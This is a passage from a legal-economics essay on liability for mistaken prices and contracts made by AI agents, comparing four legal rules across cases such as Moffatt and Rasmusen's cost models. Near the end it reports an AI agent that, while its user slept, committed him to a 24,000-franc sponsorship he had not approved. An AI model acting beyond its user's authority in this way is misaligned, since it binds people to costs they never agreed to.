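The rule is also hard on consumers, who can't test the system. Rasmusen (2004), writing about human agents, points out that a principal can often spread the fixed cost of testing an agent over many transactions. If a proper test of the pump agent costs 6,000 euros and the agent sends 12,000 quotes, the test costs the supplier 50 cents per quote. A customer buying one pump would have to pay the full 6,000 euros, if the supplier allowed the test at all.

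### Holding the deployer to everything the recipient didn't know was wrong

The actual-knowledge rule puts nearly all the risk on the supplier, for these reasons:

1. The supplier picks the model, writes its instructions, can review all its messages and can set a minimum price in the order system. It can usually prevent errors more cheaply than its customers can.
2. A supplier that has to pay for every error has a strong reason to prevent them.
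3. Buyers need to know quickly whether a deal is safe, so that they can resell the goods or plan around them.
4. A buyer who knew of the error wasn't misled, so an exception for that buyer costs honest buyers nothing.

Several scholars support parts of this. Marina Pavlovic and Florian Martin-Bariteau argued before the Moffatt decision that whoever is behind an AI agent is responsible when it goes rogue, according to the University of Ottawa's *Air Canada chatbot court case*. Hoffman warns that an "it was my agent" defence would encourage reckless deployment. It doesn't follow from either argument that only actual knowledge should defeat the recipient's claim. The clearest support for that limit is the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment about the printers, which concerned a human employee's mistake.

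Kolt gives a reason to doubt the first premise. Monitoring and incentives, the usual ways of controlling an agent, may not work well on software that makes decisions at great speed and scale and in ways nobody can interpret. The supplier might then be unable to prevent a particular error that the buyer could easily spot.

But the supplier can restrict the agent to small orders, or not use one. Rasmusen observes that if agents remain costly even when everyone takes proper care, it may be efficient to do without them. So Kolt's point doesn't show that the supplier should escape liability for errors in general.

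The rule's effect on buyers is harder to defend. A buyer who bears none of the cost of errors has no financial reason to look for them, and the exception for actual knowledge gives the buyer a reason not to look. *Unilateral Mistake* suggests a different objection. It defends a "subjective" theory that focuses on whether the parties formed an agreement at all. On that theory, a supplier that never meant to charge 40 euros can at least argue that it didn't agree to that price, even if the buyer was innocent.

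### Relying until a check is worthwhile

The checking rule is meant to make both sides careful. Nobody seems to have proposed it in this exact form for AI agents, but *The Economics of Agency Law and Contract Formation* (Rasmusen 1995) analyses a very similar rule for human agents who make contracts their principals don't want.

In Rasmusen's model, *f* is the probability of a mistaken contract and *R* is the loss it causes. The principal spends *c* on preventing mistakes and the other party spends *d*. The best outcome for the two together is the one with the lowest total cost:

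*fR* + *c* + *d*

Invented figures can show how each of Rasmusen's four legal rules affects this total. Suppose a company's purchasing agent places a wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and each wrong order wastes 600 euros. The company can spend 5 euros per order on testing its agent, which cuts the error rate to 4 per cent. The seller can spend 7 euros per order on careful reading, which halves the remaining errors.

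| If the order is a mistake | Does the company test? | Does the seller read carefully? | Total cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company always bears the loss | Yes | No | 29 euros |
| The seller always bears the loss | No | Yes | 37 euros |
| They split the loss equally | Yes | No | 29 euros |
| The company bears the loss unless the seller was careless | Yes | Yes | 24 euros |

Splitting the loss fails here because the seller wouldn't read carefully. Careful reading costs the seller 7 euros per order and prevents 12 euros of losses, but the seller would save only 6 of those. Under the last rule, the seller reads carefully because it would otherwise bear the whole loss. The company pays for the errors that careful reading misses, so it still has reason to test.

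Rasmusen notes that courts in contract cases rarely consider how careful each party was. Where they won't, Rasmusen would make whoever can more easily avoid each type of error bear the loss from it. That is usually the principal, but not always. In one example, a buyer tells a seller that the buyer's agent may buy sheep once the price of wool abroad reaches a certain level. The agent falsely says the price has reached that level, and the seller believes this without checking. The buyer isn't bound, because the seller could easily have looked up the price.

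Suppose the buyer of the pumps will spend 2,000 euros before delivery: 600 on the lorry and 1,400 on fittings that suit only these pumps. A phone call to the supplier costs 20 euros, including the time of the buyer and the clerk who answers.

As before, the 36,000-euro price gap stays out of the calculation because it is a transfer from the supplier to the buyer. The avoidable waste is the 2,000 euros, which the buyer spends for nothing if the supplier later undoes the deal. Using the probabilities of error worked out earlier for the two quotes:

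- At 40 euros, the probability is 89 per cent, so the expected waste is 1,780 euros. The buyer should make the 20-euro call.
- At 360 euros, the probability is 0.5 per cent, so the expected waste is 10 euros. The call isn't worth making.

Calling breaks even at a 1 per cent chance of error. If the buyer asks the agent instead and it confirms the 40 euros, the chance of error falls only to 88 per cent, so the buyer should still call.

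It seems right to let the buyer rely on a clerk's informed "yes". In the earlier example, that answer would still leave a 7.5 per cent chance of error, or 150 euros of expected waste, which would by itself justify another check. But a second call to the same office would probably produce the same answer, and the supplier has now had a person look at the discrepancy.

Selling at a mistaken price can waste value as well as transfer it from seller to buyer. A buyer who values a pump at only 250 euros might order it at 40, and if resale is difficult, someone who values it at 400 goes without. *Mutual And Unilateral Mistake in Contract Law* (Rasmusen and Ayres, 1993) models this with a cow sold cheaply as barren that turned out to be pregnant. If the buyer values the goods more than the seller does even when both know the truth, enforcing the sale is best. Otherwise, letting the seller cancel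 is better when the value lost by enforcing the sale exceeds the cost of cancelling times the chance that the buyer was also unaware. That chance matters because, in the model, a buyer who knows the truth will reveal it, having nothing to gain from staying quiet if the seller can cancel later.

The best argument for the discount rule uses the same arithmetic. If 2 per cent of the agent's quotes are wrong, a buyer who hasn't yet looked at the price faces an expected waste of 40 euros, so a 20-euro call about every order would pay for itself. But calls about 12,000 orders would cost 240,000 euros, and the supplier could probably fix the fault for much less. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the calls would cost ten times what they saved.

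The checking rule therefore requires a specific sign as well as a favourable calculation. If the buyer of the 360-euro pumps had 20,000 euros at stake, the expected waste would be 100 euros, and the calculation alone would require a call about a routine discount. A cautious buyer might call anyway, but one who doesn't should keep the contract, because the supplier can review large orders just as easily and knows what it meant to charge. Requiring a sign also stops a supplier from using an ordinary discount to escape a sale it regrets. In an abstract that Nelson reprints, Cohen similarly connects one version of the objective theory to the fault of a party who opportunistically claims after the fact to have been a special case.

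Legal uncertainty is the main problem. No buyer knows the real probabilities, and two judges could disagree about a pump priced at 250 euros. A buyer who wants to resell the pumps within the hour would be safer under the actual-knowledge rule.

In most cases, though, the rule doesn't need precise figures. The two pump quotes fall far on either side of 1 per cent. Even large errors in the estimates wouldn't change the answer for the cheaper quote, and the other shows no sign of error. For prices in between, a buyer can usually remove the uncertainty by asking. Asking is slower than applying a fixed threshold, but fixed thresholds only work where the parties or an exchange have agreed on one.

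### Five cases under the four rules

The table assumes that the pump buyer is an experienced wholesaler who honestly did not notice the missing zero, and that Giacomelli had accepted the dealership's first offer instead of asking for more. The employee rule needs a test for mistakes, so the table uses the American one.

| Case | Employee rule | Discount rule | Actual-knowledge rule | Checking rule |
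|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps at 40 euros | Supplier may cancel | Supplier may cancel | Sale at 40 | Supplier may cancel |
| BMW Toronto | Dealership bound | Dealership bound, because he didn't know Quinn was AI | Dealership bound | Dealership bound |
| Moffatt | Airline pays | Airline probably doesn't pay | Airline pays | Airline pays |
| One-dollar Tahoe | No sale | No sale | No sale | No sale |
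| AI buyer whose log records doubt | Supplier may cancel, as if a clerk had written the note | Supplier may cancel | Sale at 40, unless the log counts as the buyer's knowledge | Supplier may cancel |

The Tahoe case, the most famous of the five, has the same result under every rule, so it doesn't help us choose between them. In the BMW Toronto case, the discount rule has an odd consequence. If Quinn had introduced itself as an AI, Giacomelli would have had to confirm the offer with a person, so that disclosure would have protected the dealership from its own error.

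Moffatt is a harder case for the checking rule than the table suggests. The correct policy was one click away. If checking took a dollar's worth of time and about 650 dollars were at stake, it would have been worthwhile if the chance of an error was above roughly 0.15 per cent. The airline still pays because nothing in the chatbot's answer suggested a mistake. If the calculation alone decided the matter, customers would have to verify nearly everything a company tells them, even though the company could correct the answer once for everyone.

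Under the actual-knowledge rule, the parties in the last case would end up disputing what software can know. Hoffman expects lawyers to want evidence about the "state of mind" of the other side's AI agents. Gervais and Nay propose factors for deciding when AI conduct counts as intentional for a particular legal doctrine, which might allow a court to treat the log as knowledge here without doing so for every doctrine. Under the checking rule, the court can mostly avoid the issue because, whatever the agent wrote about it, the price was a tenth of the usual one and a call would have taken little effort.

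The employee rule and the checking rule give the same result in all five cases, at least under American law. They would give different results for the invented clearance sale, and for the wholesaler if a Singapore court applied its own test to the employee rule. Using both rules together seems most convincing. The employee rule can determine what a message means and whether the deployer is responsible for it, and the checking rule can determine when the recipient has to stop relying on it.

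### Consumers, businesses and AI recipients

A single rule about when to check an offer already applies differently to consumers and businesses, because a price that looks wrong to a wholesaler may look normal to a homeowner.

Consumers probably also need a presumption in their favour. They have small sums at stake, rarely keep records and would struggle to argue about probabilities in a small-claims tribunal. A court could let them rely on an AI agent's answer unless the business proves that the sign of error was obvious to someone without special knowledge. Business Law Today reads Moffatt as similarly establishing that a consumer can't be expected to check one part of a website against another. Businesses could do without the presumption, since they can train staff, compare past prices and agree on limits in advance.

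Consumers sometimes deploy agents themselves, however, and a rule that is hard on deployers can then hurt consumers. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

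Under the actual-knowledge rule, Heyneman would owe the full 24,000 francs unless the businessman knew that Heyneman hadn't approved the sponsorship. Under the checking rule, whether he owed it would depend on what the businessman had seen. If the agent had presented Heyneman as an individual looking for a speaking slot, a sudden commitment to a corporate sponsorship might have been reason to check with Heyneman himself. There would have been less reason to check if the agent had presented him as a company with a marketing budget.

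A consumer like Heyneman can't test an AI agent much better than the people who receive its messages can. Yao therefore proposes duties for developers, including building agents that verify the user's constraints and keep detailed logs. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses the American rule on individuals' input errors in connection with AI agents that exceed their authority. That rule probably wouldn't have helped Heyneman, because his agent made the mistake.

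When the recipient is itself an AI agent, the buyer's side should still have to notice at least what a competent purchasing clerk would have noticed. The employee rule rests on the argument that replacing a clerk with software shouldn't lower a supplier's duties, and that argument applies to buyers too. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) concludes that current agents based on language models are not yet reliably efficient at making contracts, but that shouldn't lower the standard for buyers who use them.

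A business that lets an AI agent buy for it could reasonably be held to a higher standard than one that uses a clerk, and have to compare every quote with the last price paid. A clerk may not have time to do this, but software can do it for a fraction of a cent without contacting the supplier. The agent would refer only unusual prices to a person, so the 20-euro calls would stay rare.

Two agents may also agree on a price when nobody is at the supplier's office. The buyer's agent can still place the order, ask the supplier about the price, and wait for an answer before booking the lorry. This prevents the waste just as well as asking before ordering, although the buyer can hardly complain if the supplier then cancels.
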